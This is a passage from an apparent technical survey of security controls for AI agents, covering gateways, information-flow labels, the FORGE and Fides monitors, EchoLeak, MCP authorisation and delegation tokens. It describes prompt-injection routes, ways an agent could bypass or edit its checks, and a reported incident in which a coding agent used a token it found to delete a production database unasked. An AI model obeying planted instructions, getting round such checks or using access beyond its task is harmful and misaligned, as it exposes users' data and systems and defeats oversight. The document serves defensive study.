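Uchibeke describes ceLLMate, a system that puts the check in a browser extension. The system uses a map of each website to translate requests into meaningful actions, and the extension blocks any request that the policy does not allow. It stopped all 12 simulated prompt injections in a test, but that is a small sample. The method also depends on an accurate map of each site.

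### Gateways that also filter replies

A gateway checks traffic between agents and tool servers, so one set of rules can cover many agents. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, which was in public preview in April 2026, scans tool descriptions for hidden instructions, applies rules to each call, and inspects the reply before the agent receives it.

Checking replies matters because a permitted request can return too much data. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, describe an agent that must summarise the issues in one engineering project. Its credential gives it access to many projects, so the issue-tracking system would accept a request for any of them. Their gateway can narrow the request to the right project, remove records and fields from the reply, and mask sensitive values in the rest.

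The gateway uses two sets of rules. The owner of the data sets the limits for all agents, and a second policy can tighten them for a particular agent but can't loosen them. A team that builds an agent therefore can't give it access that the owner has withheld.

To remove a field, the gateway has to know which fields a reply contains, but MCP tools often don't specify them. Millstone and colleagues cite a 2026 count of 1,856 tools on 100 popular open-source servers, of which only 234 (13%) described the structure of their output. For the rest, somebody has to write a description and keep it up to date.

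The gateway was tested on simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow, which companies use to track projects and support requests. In the main comparison, every agent had a prompt with six rules about handling data, and some agents also worked through the gateway. A run failed if protected data reached the agent, if an exact protected value appeared in the answer, or if a forbidden change went through. The failure rate was 57.6% with the prompt alone and 0.2% with the prompt and the gateway.

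The definition of failure partly explains the size of that gap. A run fails once the agent reads a secret, and the agent often can't know that a record contains one until it has read the record. No prompt could prevent this, but a gateway can remove the secret before the agent sees it. The result is good evidence for filtering replies, but weaker evidence that the agents were disobeying their instructions.

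The gateway also reduced the share of tasks that agents fulfilled, regardless of safety, from 79.1% to 60.9%. But the share they completed usefully and without a leak rose by about 22 percentage points. Four final answers still contained an exact protected value that the agent had never received but had worked out from other information. In another run, the number of records left after filtering revealed something about the hidden ones.

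### The request that went straight to the service

A second database deletion, in April 2026, shows why the receiving service matters. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 in the code editor Cursor deleted the live database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, causing a 30-hour outage.

The hosting company Railway published its own account of what appears to be the same incident. According to Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, nobody had asked the agent to delete a database. It was trying to fix an unrelated problem and treated deletion as a reasonable step. It found an access token, which works like a password, on the user's computer and used it to send a delete request straight to Railway's API. The token gave access to everything in the customer's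 account.

Railway's protections against accidental deletion did not cover its API. A person who deleted a database through the website had 48 hours to undo it, but the same request through the API took effect at once, because the company had designed the API for scripts whose authors knew what they wanted. The API received a valid token and a valid request, and could not detect that an agent had misjudged its task.

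Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API. The OECD entry mentions significant data loss, but Abdelwahab reports that Railway recovered the database and that the customer has all its data back.

Few of the earlier checks would have prevented this. Removing a "delete database" tool from the agent's list would not have helped, because the agent did not use one. A gateway for MCP tools would not have received the request. A sandbox might have helped if somebody had set it to stop the agent from reading the file with the token or from connecting to Railway. Only Railway's own service was certain to receive the request, because nothing else could carry out the deletion.

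A check that the agent can bypass does not provide complete mediation, however good its rule, because some requests never reach it. Suppose a firm's gateway lets its mail assistant send messages only to colleagues. If the assistant also has a shell, and the password for the mail account is stored on the same computer, it can connect directly to the mail server and send messages to anyone.

The firm can close this route by storing the password in the gateway, where the assistant cannot read it. Millstone and colleagues keep credentials behind their gateway. They explicitly assume complete mediation in their security proofs, so the proofs apply only where the organisation has closed the other routes.

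The agent must also be unable to change or switch off the check, which is Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor be tamper-proof. Eisele's hook and its settings were ordinary files in the project folder, so an agent with unrestricted shell commands could have edited them. Claude Code has a mode that skips all permission prompts, even for changes to its own settings folder. Anthropic advises using this mode only in isolated environments, and lets an organisation disable it through settings that individual users can't override.

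### Rules that apply in one product and not in another

Coverage gaps also arise when a company offers the same agent in several forms. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, works in code editors, in a command-line program called Copilot CLI, in a separate app, and as a "cloud agent" on GitHub's servers. GitHub warns administrators that "not every policy applies to every available surface". The setting "Copilot can search the web", for instance, has no effect on the cloud agent's internet access.

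A more serious example is content exclusion, which lets an administrator list files that Copilot should ignore, such as sensitive code. In August 2026, GitHub's *Configuring content exclusion for your repository* still warned that Copilot CLI and the agent mode in code editors did not support it. Copilot could therefore be blocked from a file in one window but still read it in another on the same computer.

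GitHub closed part of this gap on 2 September, when it made content exclusions generally available in the Copilot app and command-line program (*Content exclusions generally available in Copilot app and CLI*, 2026). The announcement does not mention agent mode in editors, so an administrator who relies on exclusions in that mode should test them.

Two of Copilot's other controls have similar limits:

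- A firewall restricts which internet addresses the cloud agent can reach. GitHub applies it only to programs that the agent starts through its shell tool, and only in the GitHub Actions environment. It does not cover MCP servers or the steps that prepare the agent's environment, and GitHub warns that sophisticated attacks may bypass it.
- A list of approved MCP servers, described in GitHub's *MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings* (2026), worked in the app, the command-line program and one editor, VS Code, when it launched in August. Administrators can identify a server by its address, its command or its name. GitHub does not regard the name as a security control, because users can rename servers.

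An administrator who has switched on a rule therefore still needs to know where it runs. The most direct way to find out is to try a forbidden action in each product and see whether it fails.

### How much delay do the checks add?

Checks that follow fixed rules are fast compared with the model. Uppala says a model typically takes between half a second and 30 seconds to respond.

| Check | Reported delay |
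|---|---|
| Microsoft's toolkit, applying rules to one call | Less than 1 millisecond |
| Uppala's proxy, listing the permitted tools | Median 1.5 milliseconds; 99% of requests within 4.4 |
| Uchibeke's hook, authorising one call | Median 53 milliseconds |
| ceLLMate, checking browser traffic | 7% to 15% extra |

These figures are not directly comparable. Uppala measured the proxy on a single machine, with no network delay, and a database lookup took nearly all of the 1.5 milliseconds. Uchibeke's hook can consult a service over the internet, which probably explains much of the difference. At 53 milliseconds per call, a task with 100 tool calls would take about five seconds longer, which few users would notice in a job lasting several minutes.

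Speed is therefore a poor reason to leave out a simple check. Giving the check enough information is harder than making it fast. Errico points out that an agent with permission to read customer records and send email can leak the records to an outsider by doing one right after the other. In April 2026, Microsoft's toolkit judged each call separately and could not yet detect a harmful sequence of permitted calls. Errico proposes that the checking system record the user's request, the agent's earlier actions and the data the agent has read, and suspend an action when this record leaves the risk unclear.

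## How can a check take account of where data came from?

Suppose a firm lets its mail assistant write to an outside supplier. The assistant emails the supplier a paragraph from the firm's public brochure. Later, it reads a document from the supplier, and a hidden instruction in that document makes it open a secret merger file and email the supplier a paragraph from it. The assistant sends both emails by calling `send_email` with the same permitted recipient. Only the body differs, and a filter on the body may miss the merger plans if they are paraphrased.

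A rule that checks each call separately will usually allow both emails or block both. Uchibeke, whose hook works this way, acknowledges that the hook does not stop attacks on content or harmful side effects of permitted actions. To distinguish the two emails, a check needs their provenance, the record of which sources influenced each one.

### Labels for trust and secrecy

Information-flow control keeps such a record by labelling data and carrying the labels along as a program uses the data. A trust ("integrity") label shows whether an outsider could have written the data, and a secrecy ("confidentiality") label shows who may read it. The supplier's document is untrusted, while the merger file is trusted but secret.

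Microsoft researchers built an agent called Fides around these labels. In their scheme, described by Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, anything made from several inputs takes on the restrictions of all of them:

```
trust(output)   = untrusted, if any input is untrusted
readers(output) = readers(input 1) ∩ readers(input 2) ∩ ...
```

The symbol ∩ keeps only the people on every list. Suppose the employee, Priya and the finance director may read the budget, while the employee, Priya and the sales team may read a customer report. Only the employee and Priya may then read a summary of both. If the summary also includes a stranger's email, it becomes untrusted.

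Costa and colleagues give two basic rules that use the labels:

- A tool call with real consequences may go ahead only if nothing untrusted influenced it.
- Data may go only to people whom its label allows to read it.

Each rule would allow the morning email and block the afternoon one. The secrecy rule alone does not prevent prompt injection, but it limits the damage, because an attacker who controls the assistant can only make it send data to people already allowed to read that data. The trust rule alone would let an employee deliberately send a secret to an outsider, because it treats a request free of untrusted influence as intentional.

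### Two controlled exceptions

Without exceptions, these rules would block a lot of ordinary work, such as paying invoices that outsiders write or showing secret accounts to an auditor. Zhou and Zhang describe the two usual exceptions. *Endorsement* lets lower-trust data influence a protected decision, and *declassification* releases restricted data where a policy authorises it. A firm might endorse the account number on an invoice once it matches the supplier's record, or declassify a summary of the accounts for the auditor.

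An exception is only as reliable as the mechanism that grants it. Costa and colleagues mention that a system could upgrade a document to "trusted" after a classifier finds no injected instructions in it. They warn that relying on such a classifier can weaken the guarantee, since an attacker who fools it gets a malicious document marked as trusted.

### How FORGE reaches a denial

FORGE is a monitor that adds provenance checks to existing agents. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) called an earlier version PCAS in *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems*. As an agent works, FORGE records each message, tool call and tool result as an event and links it to the earlier events it may depend on. Before an action takes effect, FORGE checks the action and everything it depends on against a policy.

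Their main example follows the same course as the afternoon email. A simplified version of its event graph looks like this, with Palumbo and colleagues' numbers for the three most important events:

```
The user's request
   ↓
The agent opens a vendor's document
   ↓
v3: the document's text                [untrusted input]
   ↓
The agent opens an internal file
   ↓
v5: the file's text                    [sensitive input]
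   ↓
v6: a proposed email to an outsider
```

The policy uses Datalog, a language of if-then rules with a long history in access control. In Datalog, `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and". The rules for this example amount to the following:

```
1  Tainted(e)   :- UntrustedInput(e).
2  Tainted(e)   :- DependsOn(e, s), Tainted(s).
3  HasSecret(e) :- SensitiveInput(e).
4  HasSecret(e) :- DependsOn(e, s), HasSecret(s).
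5  Deny(a)      :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

In plain words:

1. An event is tainted if it is untrusted input.
2. An event is tainted if it depends on a tainted event.
3. An event carries a secret if it is sensitive input.
4. An event carries a secret if it depends on an event that carries one.
5. FORGE denies an action if it sends something outside, is tainted, and carries a secret.

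Rules 2 and 4 refer to themselves, so they pass a label along a chain of any length. FORGE derives the denial as follows.

| Step | New fact | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | v3 is tainted | It is untrusted input (rule 1) |
| 2 | v6 is tainted | It depends on v3 through the events between them (rule 2, applied at each link) |
| 3 | v5 carries a secret | It is sensitive input (rule 3) |
| 4 | v6 carries a secret | It depends on v5 (rule 4) |
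| 5 | FORGE denies v6 | It is an external email, is tainted, and carries a secret (rule 5) |

The email does not go out, and the agent receives a message explaining why. If the agent had opened only public files, steps 3 and 4 would fail and the email would go out. It would also go out if the agent had opened the secret file without reading the vendor's document, because step 2 would fail. This policy treats the release of a secret as intentional unless untrusted text could have caused it, so it does not protect the firm from an employee's bad judgement.

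A graph is more useful than an ordinary log when several agents work at once. Suppose one agent reads the vendor's document, and a minute later another agent emails a customer, having received nothing from the first. A log shows the document before the email, and a rule based on that order might block the email. The graph contains no path between the two events, so the email is not tainted.

### What the guarantee assumes

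Palumbo and colleagues guarantee that an action the policy denies never runs, provided two assumptions hold. The first is complete mediation, meaning that every relevant action passes through FORGE. The second is what they call "faithful observation", meaning that the recorded events, dependencies and identities are accurate. The check may block harmless work if the graph contains an extra link, and it can miss an attack if a real link is missing.

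Both assumptions can fail. FORGE covers tool calls in several common agent frameworks and requests made through two popular web libraries. It does not check network connections that an agent's code opens some other way. The graph may also be incomplete if a tool starts several tasks at once and FORGE makes a decision before recording their messages.

The guarantee also doesn't cover whether the policy is right. Somebody has to decide which documents are sensitive and which sources are untrusted. If a language model translates a company's written policy into Datalog, people still have to compare the rules with the original, as they do with NOMOS.

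### Why labels spread too far

Once the agent has read both the vendor's document and the secret file, FORGE's rules would block even an email to the vendor saying only "Thanks, I received it", because rule 4 does not check whether the email contains the secret. A language model processes its whole context together, and nobody can reliably tell which parts influenced a particular sentence. The safe assumption is that everything in the context influenced everything the model writes afterwards, so one stranger's email can make every later action untrusted.

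Costa and colleagues measured how the check affected task completion on AgentDojo, the simulated workplace from earlier sections, with GPT-4o as the model. The table gives the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Office suite | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard agent, no label checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Standard agent with label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
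| Fides with label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Label checks cut the standard agent's results by half or more in every category except travel, where many tools may run in an untrusted context as long as no secret gets out. Fides recovers part of the loss by keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans the task.

When a tool returns data that would make the context less trusted, Fides stores the data in a variable and gives the planning model only the variable's name. Suppose the employee asks the assistant to send a summary of three recent emails to Priya:

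1. The assistant fetches the emails, and Fides replaces their untrusted text with a name such as `emails_0`.
2. The planning model asks a separate model, which has no tools, to summarise `emails_0`. Fides stores the result as `summary_0`.
3. The planning model calls the mail tool with Priya as the recipient and `summary_0` as the body. Fides inserts the real text just before the call.

An instruction hidden in an email cannot change the recipient, because the planning model never reads it. It can still affect the summary. For example, Costa and colleagues note that an email might cause the separate model to return an empty summary.

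Some tasks depend on what an email says, such as "add a meeting to my calendar if somebody has asked for one". For these, the planning model can send the separate model a yes-or-no question. The answer comes from an untrusted email, but a policy may endorse it because it contains only one bit of information, which is too little to hold an instruction.

Even a one-bit answer can decide something important. Zhou and Zhang give the example of asking a source whether a draft is approved for external release, where a "yes" could send confidential data out of the organisation. They argue that a system should also check whether the source has the authority to make that decision. A system may reasonably rely on an email to determine whether somebody asked for a meeting, but it should not let an outsider's email decide whether the firm releases its accounts.

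### What Fides prevents and what it misses

Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks against the standard agent. Hiding untrusted text reduced this to 21 even without label checks. With the checks on, they counted none against Fides, meaning that no attack broke the policies. Under AgentDojo's own scoring, three attacks succeeded, all on Slack, but the researchers excluded these after reviewing them by hand. In some of the cases they excluded across their tests, the policy had permitted the action, such as posting a harmless message without a web link.

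Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, so the labels covered every place where an attack could appear. A real firm would have to work out those places itself. Some labels are easy to derive, such as an email's readers from its list of recipients, but that list can be incomplete because people forward emails.

Fides limits direct flows of data but leaves some indirect ones open. Suppose an agent reads a secret sales report and posts a public "good morning" message only if sales have risen. The message contains no secret data, but anyone who knows the arrangement can tell from it that sales have risen. Preventing this would essentially mean forbidding all public actions after the agent has read anything secret, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive.

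The model, rather than the rules, caused some of the failures. GPT-4o often confused variable names or fetched untrusted data that it did not need. With o1, an OpenAI model designed for longer reasoning, Fides completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. The trust rule caused other failures by design, because many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rule forbids.

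Researchers have tried other ways to stop labels from spreading. Costa and colleagues describe a method that finds a smaller set of messages that leads the model to a similar reply, then labels the reply based only on those messages. CaMeL, as Zhou and Zhang describe it, separates planning from data processing and tracks how individual values depend on one another. They also mention APPA, which lets an agent continue in an isolated branch after a check blocks its current path.

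### Checking each argument

Palumbo and colleagues instead wrote a FORGE policy that checks where each argument came from, even when the context as a whole is untrusted. Its main requirements are:

- The destination must come from the user's request or another trusted source.
- The user must have asked for this kind of effect, such as a deletion or a cancellation.
- The specific target must come from the user or from records that the operator maintains, or be the one that the user's description picks out.

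After reading a hostile document, the mail assistant is still allowed to write to Priya, because the employee named her, but not to an address that appears only in the document.

A request such as "delete the largest file" is harder to check because the user never names the file. FORGE recalculates which file is the largest from the list that the tool returned, and allows the deletion only if the agent chose that file. An agent could get around this by listing the files again after the first deletion, which makes the next file the largest. To prevent this, FORGE also blocks the deletion if a different file is the largest in any list in the agent's history.

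The table compares this provenance policy with Fides's policy on AgentDojo, again with GPT-4o. In every row, the software repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, which helps the model stay on task.

| Added defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| A model picks the permitted tools in advance | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
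| FORGE with Fides's policy | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |
| FORGE with the provenance policy | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |

The provenance policy let the agent complete nearly twice as many tasks as Fides's policy did, with about the same security. It denied at least one call in 151 of 485 harmless runs, while Fides's policy did so in 287. Agents also recovered from a denial more often under the provenance policy, finishing 36 of those 151 runs, compared with 10 of the 287.

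However, this comparison leaves out the main strength of Fides, its use of variables and a separate model to keep untrusted text away from the planner. Palumbo and colleagues enforced only the Fides policy, on AgentDojo's standard agent. In Costa and colleagues' tests, the full Fides system completed about 52% of AgentDojo's tasks, weighted by the number of tasks in each environment. The provenance policy completed 57.3% without the repeated request, so its advantage over Fides may be closer to 5 percentage points than to 29. Even this comparison is rough, because the two teams labelled the data differently.

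The table also shows good results for choosing the tools in advance, which preserved more useful work than either FORGE policy and stopped most of the attacks. But this method cannot prevent misuse of a tool the task needs, and all these figures come from tests with fixed attack texts.

Most of the attacks that still succeeded against the provenance policy were harmless. AgentDojo counts one of its Slack attacks as successful if the agent attempts the calls, and FORGE blocked all of those calls. Without these cases, the attack success rate falls from 0.9% to 0.2%. The rest involved the agent's final answer, for example when it recommended the attacker's hotel. FORGE could not prevent this because it checked only tool calls in this test.

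In a few runs without the repeated request, an attack also made the agent book the most expensive hotel in Paris. The user had asked for a hotel on the same dates, and the policy did not check price or rating. Progent's tests left out similar attacks.

### Other uses of an event graph

FORGE can also enforce rules about the order of events. Palumbo and colleagues tested this on MALADE, a team of agents that looks for links between drugs and health problems. One of the agents had to get a supervisor's approval in each session before it used the US drug regulator's data. The agents made 40 unauthorised requests in 15 trials without FORGE. They attempted another 40 in 15 trials with it, but FORGE blocked them all. All 15 answers were correct in both sets of trials. The average trial took 67.3 seconds with FORGE and 59.4 without it, because the agent had to ask for approval after each denial.

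In simulated customer service, PCAS raised policy compliance from 48% to 93%. The later tests of FORGE measured task completion, which rose from 74.7% to 81.5% for an airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for a shop. Blocking a bad action can help an agent finish its task, because the denial explains what to fix. But task completion is a poor measure of compliance. Without FORGE, the shop agents looked up products before verifying the customer in 17 trials, and 13 of those still got full marks.

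A smaller demonstration used GitHub's Copilot in a code editor. The policy blocked the agent from publishing code unless a security scan had passed since the last edit. The agent wrote a search feature with a SQL injection flaw that the project's own tests did not catch. FORGE blocked the attempt to publish, the required scan found the flaw, and the agent fixed it. However, the rule recognised publishing by the text `git push` in a shell command, so a differently written command might get past it, as with the Claude Code rules described earlier.

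Another demonstration dealt with memory in the personal assistant OpenClaw. One agent served a person's manager, project team and clients and kept all their conversations in one memory, so details from a private chat could appear in a reply to the manager. Palumbo and colleagues split this agent into four with separate memories and checked the messages between them. When the manager's agent asked whether "Alex" was free that week, the first draft of the reply mentioned doctor's appointments and a failed client pitch. FORGE blocked it, and the second draft said only when Alex was busy or free.

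That check relied on a language model to recognise private reasons in the text, so it could miss a cleverly worded one. The graph can enforce who may ask whom and which approvals must come first, but judging the content of a message requires a classifier or a person.

### A rule of thumb for agent designers

Labels and event graphs take work to set up, so some security specialists suggest a simpler test. Willison (2025) warns against any system that combines access to private data, exposure to malicious text, and a way to send data out. He calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Uchibeke cites a version by Bhattarai and Vu that broadens the third part to the ability to take any external action.

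The test is useful because a designer can apply it before writing any rules, and it does not depend on detecting attacks. An instruction planted in a stranger's email cannot make an agent leak private data if the agent has no such data or has no way to send it out.

As a strict rule, though, it would forbid much of what people want agents to do. The mail assistant reads outside messages, opens company files and sends email, so it has all three abilities. The firm would have to remove one or accept the risk. FORGE's rule 5 applies the same idea to single actions. The assistant may have all three abilities but may not send an email outside the firm after both untrusted text and a secret have influenced it.

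Passing the test also does not make an agent safe. Willison's version is about stolen data, so an agent with no private data could pass it and still delete files or pay the wrong person after reading a hostile document. Bhattarai and Vu's third part includes such actions, but an agent fails their version only if it also has access to privileged data. Dividing the three parts among several agents helps only if the agents do not share a memory or pass each other unchecked messages, as the OpenClaw example shows. A designer may also overlook a way for data to get out.

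### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office software, had such an overlooked route. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs found that an outsider could steal internal data by sending an employee one email. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, calls this an "LLM Scope Violation" and warns that other chatbots and agents may have the same weakness.

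The employee only had to ask Copilot an ordinary question later, without opening the email or clicking on anything. Copilot would retrieve the outsider's email along with internal files, and the hidden instructions could then make it put sensitive details into its reply. Copilot had no tool for sending email, but according to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), the data left when the employee's software displayed the reply and automatically contacted an outside server.

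The attack got past a classifier for injected instructions, a filter on links in replies, and a list of permitted web domains. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and the researchers published their findings in June. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* gives the flaw's severity as 9.3 out of 10, and reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited it and customers did not need to do anything.

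Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection used to steal data from a working product. That claim seems too strong, because the known attack was a researchers' demonstration. Willison wrote at the time that similar attacks had already appeared in a dozen products and that EchoLeak was an extended variant of them.

Reddy and Gujral recommend provenance-based access control, among other fixes. Labels suit this case well in principle, because the email was untrusted, the files were secret, and the reply combined them in a request to an outside server. But the check would have to cover the display of the reply. Costa and colleagues treat replies to the user as harmless by default, though they also explain how to check them. Palumbo and colleagues did not check final answers in their AgentDojo tests. Neither system, set up as in those tests, would have blocked the request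 that carried the data out. Fides might still have helped earlier by keeping the email's text away from the planning model.

Microsoft's changes reportedly included an option to keep outside messages out of Copilot's context in some situations. This removes the untrusted part of the trifecta, but Copilot may then miss information the employee wanted. Even after these changes, Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) reported another command-injection flaw in June 2026 that let an unauthorised attacker obtain information over a network.

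## On whose authority does an agent act?

The agent that deleted PocketOS's database had found a token that gave full access to the customer's hosting account, although its task needed very little of that access. Many agents have this much access from the start, because the quickest way to connect an agent to a service is to give it the user's credential. The agent can then do anything the user can do, whatever its task.

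An agent that uses an employee's credential gets the employee's access without the judgement that normally limits its use. An employee who can open ten thousand customer records usually opens a few and decides what to copy elsewhere. Millstone and colleagues point out that an agent with the same credential can read every record within reach and put the text straight into its context, along with any instructions planted there.

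Developers usually let an agent use a password or token by storing it where the agent runs, which Yu, Geng and colleagues (2026) call "authorization by exposure" in *SUDP*. If a prompt injection gets the agent to reveal the credential, the attacker can keep using the account long after the agent has stopped. *SUDP* cites an audit of 17,022 agent skills, which are reusable packages of instructions and code. The audit found that 520, about 3%, leaked credentials.

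### An identity for the agent

If an agent logs in as its user, the service's records show only the user's name, and the user may have to change their own password to shut the agent out. Giving the agent a separate identity avoids both problems.

*AIP* (Prakash, 2026) proposes giving each agent an identity document that lists its public keys, its limits on delegation and an expiry date. The agent signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A long-lived agent has an identifier tied to its organisation's web domain. A sub-agent created for a single task can use its public key as its identifier, so nobody has to look up the key.

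Many tool servers have lacked much simpler checks. Prakash cites a 2025 scan of about 2,000 MCP servers that found none authenticated its callers. Even reliably identifying the caller does not establish what the user has allowed the agent to do.

### What MCP's authorisation rules cover

MCP's current rules date from 28 July 2026 and build on OAuth 2.1, a standard that lets a person give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the process. For a mail assistant that needs a file server, it would go like this:

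1. The assistant's software contacts the file server without a token. The server refuses and names the scope, or type of permission, that the request needs, such as `files:read`.
2. The software opens a browser page where the user can approve the access.
3. An authorisation server issues a token for that scope and that file server, and the software includes the token in every request.
4. If the assistant later tries to change a file, the file server refuses again and names `files:write`. The software can then request a token with more permissions.

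Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a server to reject any token issued for a different server. It also forbids a server from forwarding tokens it receives to the services behind it, and recommends short-lived tokens so that a stolen one soon stops working.

These rules are optional and cover only servers that communicate over HTTP, the web's standard protocol. A tool server that the software starts on the user's computer normally takes its credentials from its environment, which can amount to authorisation by exposure.

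Permissions can also build up during a task. When the software requests more access, it includes the old scopes along with the new ones so that earlier operations keep working. By the end of a long task, the agent's token may include every permission that any step required.

The larger gap is that scopes are coarse. For example, `files:write` does not specify which file the assistant may change. *AuthZen Profile for Model Context Protocol Tool Authorization* (Tulshibagwale and Olivier, 2026) is a draft standard for sending a tool call's arguments to a policy decision point before the tool runs. In June 2026, the Model Context Protocol authorisation group listed per-tool scopes and finer-grained permissions as active work, and was still collecting examples of access that passes through chains of agents.

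### Tokens that can only be narrowed

Suppose the mail assistant asks a second agent to check the figures in the budget. If the assistant passes on its own token, the second agent gets all of the assistant's permissions. Under OAuth, only the authorisation server can issue a narrower token.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev et al., 2026) argues that an agent that delegates part of a task should pass on only the permissions that part needs. In the paper's example, a token for a Google Drive server grants read-only access to a single project's folder. Each agent in a chain can add restrictions for the next.

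Macaroons, a token format from 2014, let the holder add restrictions. However, Prakash notes that a service needs the original secret key to check a macaroon, so any service that can check macaroons can also forge them. Prakash's tokens use public-key signatures instead. The person or system that starts the task signs a first block containing the permissions, a spending limit, an expiry time and the maximum number of delegations. Each agent that delegates adds a signed block, which can narrow these limits but not widen them. In tests, the system rejected all 600 attempted attacks, which included delegating too many times. But the signatures will still be correct if a planted instruction fools an agent into misusing a valid token within its limits.

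Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, write the narrowing rule as a set of conditions. If a parent token allows action *a* on resource *r*, with *b* calls, expiry time *e* and *d* further delegations, the child token (marked ′) must satisfy:

a′ = a,  r′ = r,  b′ ≤ b,  e′ ≤ e,  d′ < d

The child therefore gets the same action on the same resource, with no more calls than its parent, no later expiry, and fewer delegations left. In a sample policy for a bank, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and works once. Before each call, a gateway checks every link in the chain, including whether anyone has revoked it.

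No attack succeeded on AgentDojo when an agent running GPT-5.4 used this system. AgentDojo's tasks involve one agent at a time, so that result does not test the delegation rule. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested delegation in their own scenarios, and the system blocked every unauthorised attempt.

### Keeping the secret away from the agent

A narrow token limits what an attacker can steal, but the agent still holds it. SUDP, the protocol by Yu, Geng and colleagues, gives the secret to a separate program called a custodian. To send the budget summary, the mail assistant would go through these steps:

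1. The assistant proposes one exact operation, such as sending this text to Priya.
2. The employee reviews the operation and signs an approval with a trusted device. The signature covers only this operation and works only for this request.
3. The custodian checks the signature, uses the mail credential to send the message, and returns the result to the assistant.

The custodian stores the credential encrypted, and the employee's approval supplies the key that unlocks it, so someone who copied the custodian's files would not get a usable credential. An attacker who could read the custodian's memory during an operation might still get one, unless the custodian runs on special hardware.

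According to the SUDP researchers' own comparison, existing credential proxies hide the secret to varying degrees but do not tie its use to an operation the user approved. Delegation protocols record more about who approved what, but leave the agent holding something reusable. SUDP ties each use to an approved operation and leaves the agent nothing reusable, but the user must approve every operation. The software adds less than a millisecond per call, so nearly all of the delay comes from waiting for the user. An agent that has been tricked can still propose a harmful operation, and the user may sign it.

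### A grant to write to Alice

A limit the user approved can also be lost before it reaches the service that carries out the action. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user lets an agent send one summary to one business contact. The system records this correctly in a policy, but then issues the agent a credential with a general permission to send mail.

The mail service confirms that the credential is valid. It has no record of the approved text or recipient, so it would also deliver S to Bob, or a different document to Alice. Every component has followed its own rules, but none has enforced the user's restriction. An MCP scope such as `mail:send` would not enforce it either. The system must either have the mail service check the restriction or enforce it before the request reaches the service.

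Zhou and Zhang state the general condition that an implementation may allow only the effects that the approved policy allows.

α(ℰ(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

Here *P* is the approved policy, and *M(P)* is the set of credentials and checks that implement it. *ℰ* gives all the effects those controls allow, and *α* translates them into the policy's terms, such as "send S to Alice". *⟦P⟧* is everything the policy allows, and ⊆ means that everything on the left is also on the right.

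In the example, the right side contains only "send S to Alice", while the left also contains "send S to Bob". The condition fails even if the agent never writes to Bob, because it concerns what the agent could do. Testing only the agent's behaviour could therefore miss the problem. An implementation that blocked all mail would meet the condition, so meeting it rules out excess permission but does not ensure that the agent can do its job.

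A program can check the condition only if somebody has described each tool's effects accurately. Zhou and Zhang propose "effect contracts", which list the resources a tool may access, the data it may send, the recipients, and the changes it may make. Somebody must keep these contracts up to date, because a tool that starts forwarding data to another company may keep the same name and arguments even though its effects no longer fit the grant.

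### One purchase, two buyers

Some limits apply to a whole task, so no single credential can enforce them. Suppose a user authorises an agent to buy one item. The agent delegates to two purchasing agents and allows each to buy one. Each obeys its own limit, but the user gets two items.

Narrowing alone does not prevent this. A parent token with one call left could produce two child tokens with one call each, and both would satisfy b′ ≤ b. The system also has to count purchases made with either child token against one shared limit.

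Zhou and Zhang's solution is a shared reservation. Before buying, an agent must reserve part of the task's allowance, which makes that part unavailable to other agents. The system has to check the remaining allowance and reserve it in one indivisible step. Otherwise, two agents could both pass the check when only one item is left, and both take it.

Retries can break the same limit. If a shop does not answer in time, the agent cannot tell whether the order went through. Ordinary software resends the request with the same identifier so that the shop can recognise the duplicate. An agent may instead try another shop or split the order, and the new request will not match the old one.

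The system should keep the item reserved until somebody finds out what happened to the first order. Releasing it too soon could lead to a second purchase, but holding it indefinitely could stop useful work. The solution is to check the original order's status with the shop, if the shop provides it.

### What revocation can no longer undo

According to Zhou and Zhang, the effect of withdrawing a grant depends on how far the operation has got, so withdrawal may not stop everything, even if the user expects it to.

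| When the user revokes the grant | What revocation does |
|---|---|
| The agent has not yet read the data | It blocks the read |
| The agent has stored a copy | It blocks further reads, but the copy needs its own controls |
| The agent has submitted a request and the outcome is unknown | It blocks a retry, but the service may still carry out the original request |
| The recipient has the information | It cannot recall the information |

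A refund can compensate for an unwanted purchase, but nothing comparable exists for a disclosed secret.

Software can revoke access faster than a person can. In Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's system, each agent starts with a trust score of 0.8 and loses 30% of its current score whenever the system refuses a request or flags an action as abnormal. Two such events bring the score to 0.39, and the agent loses permission to change anything. A third brings it to 0.27, and the system revokes all the agent's permissions.

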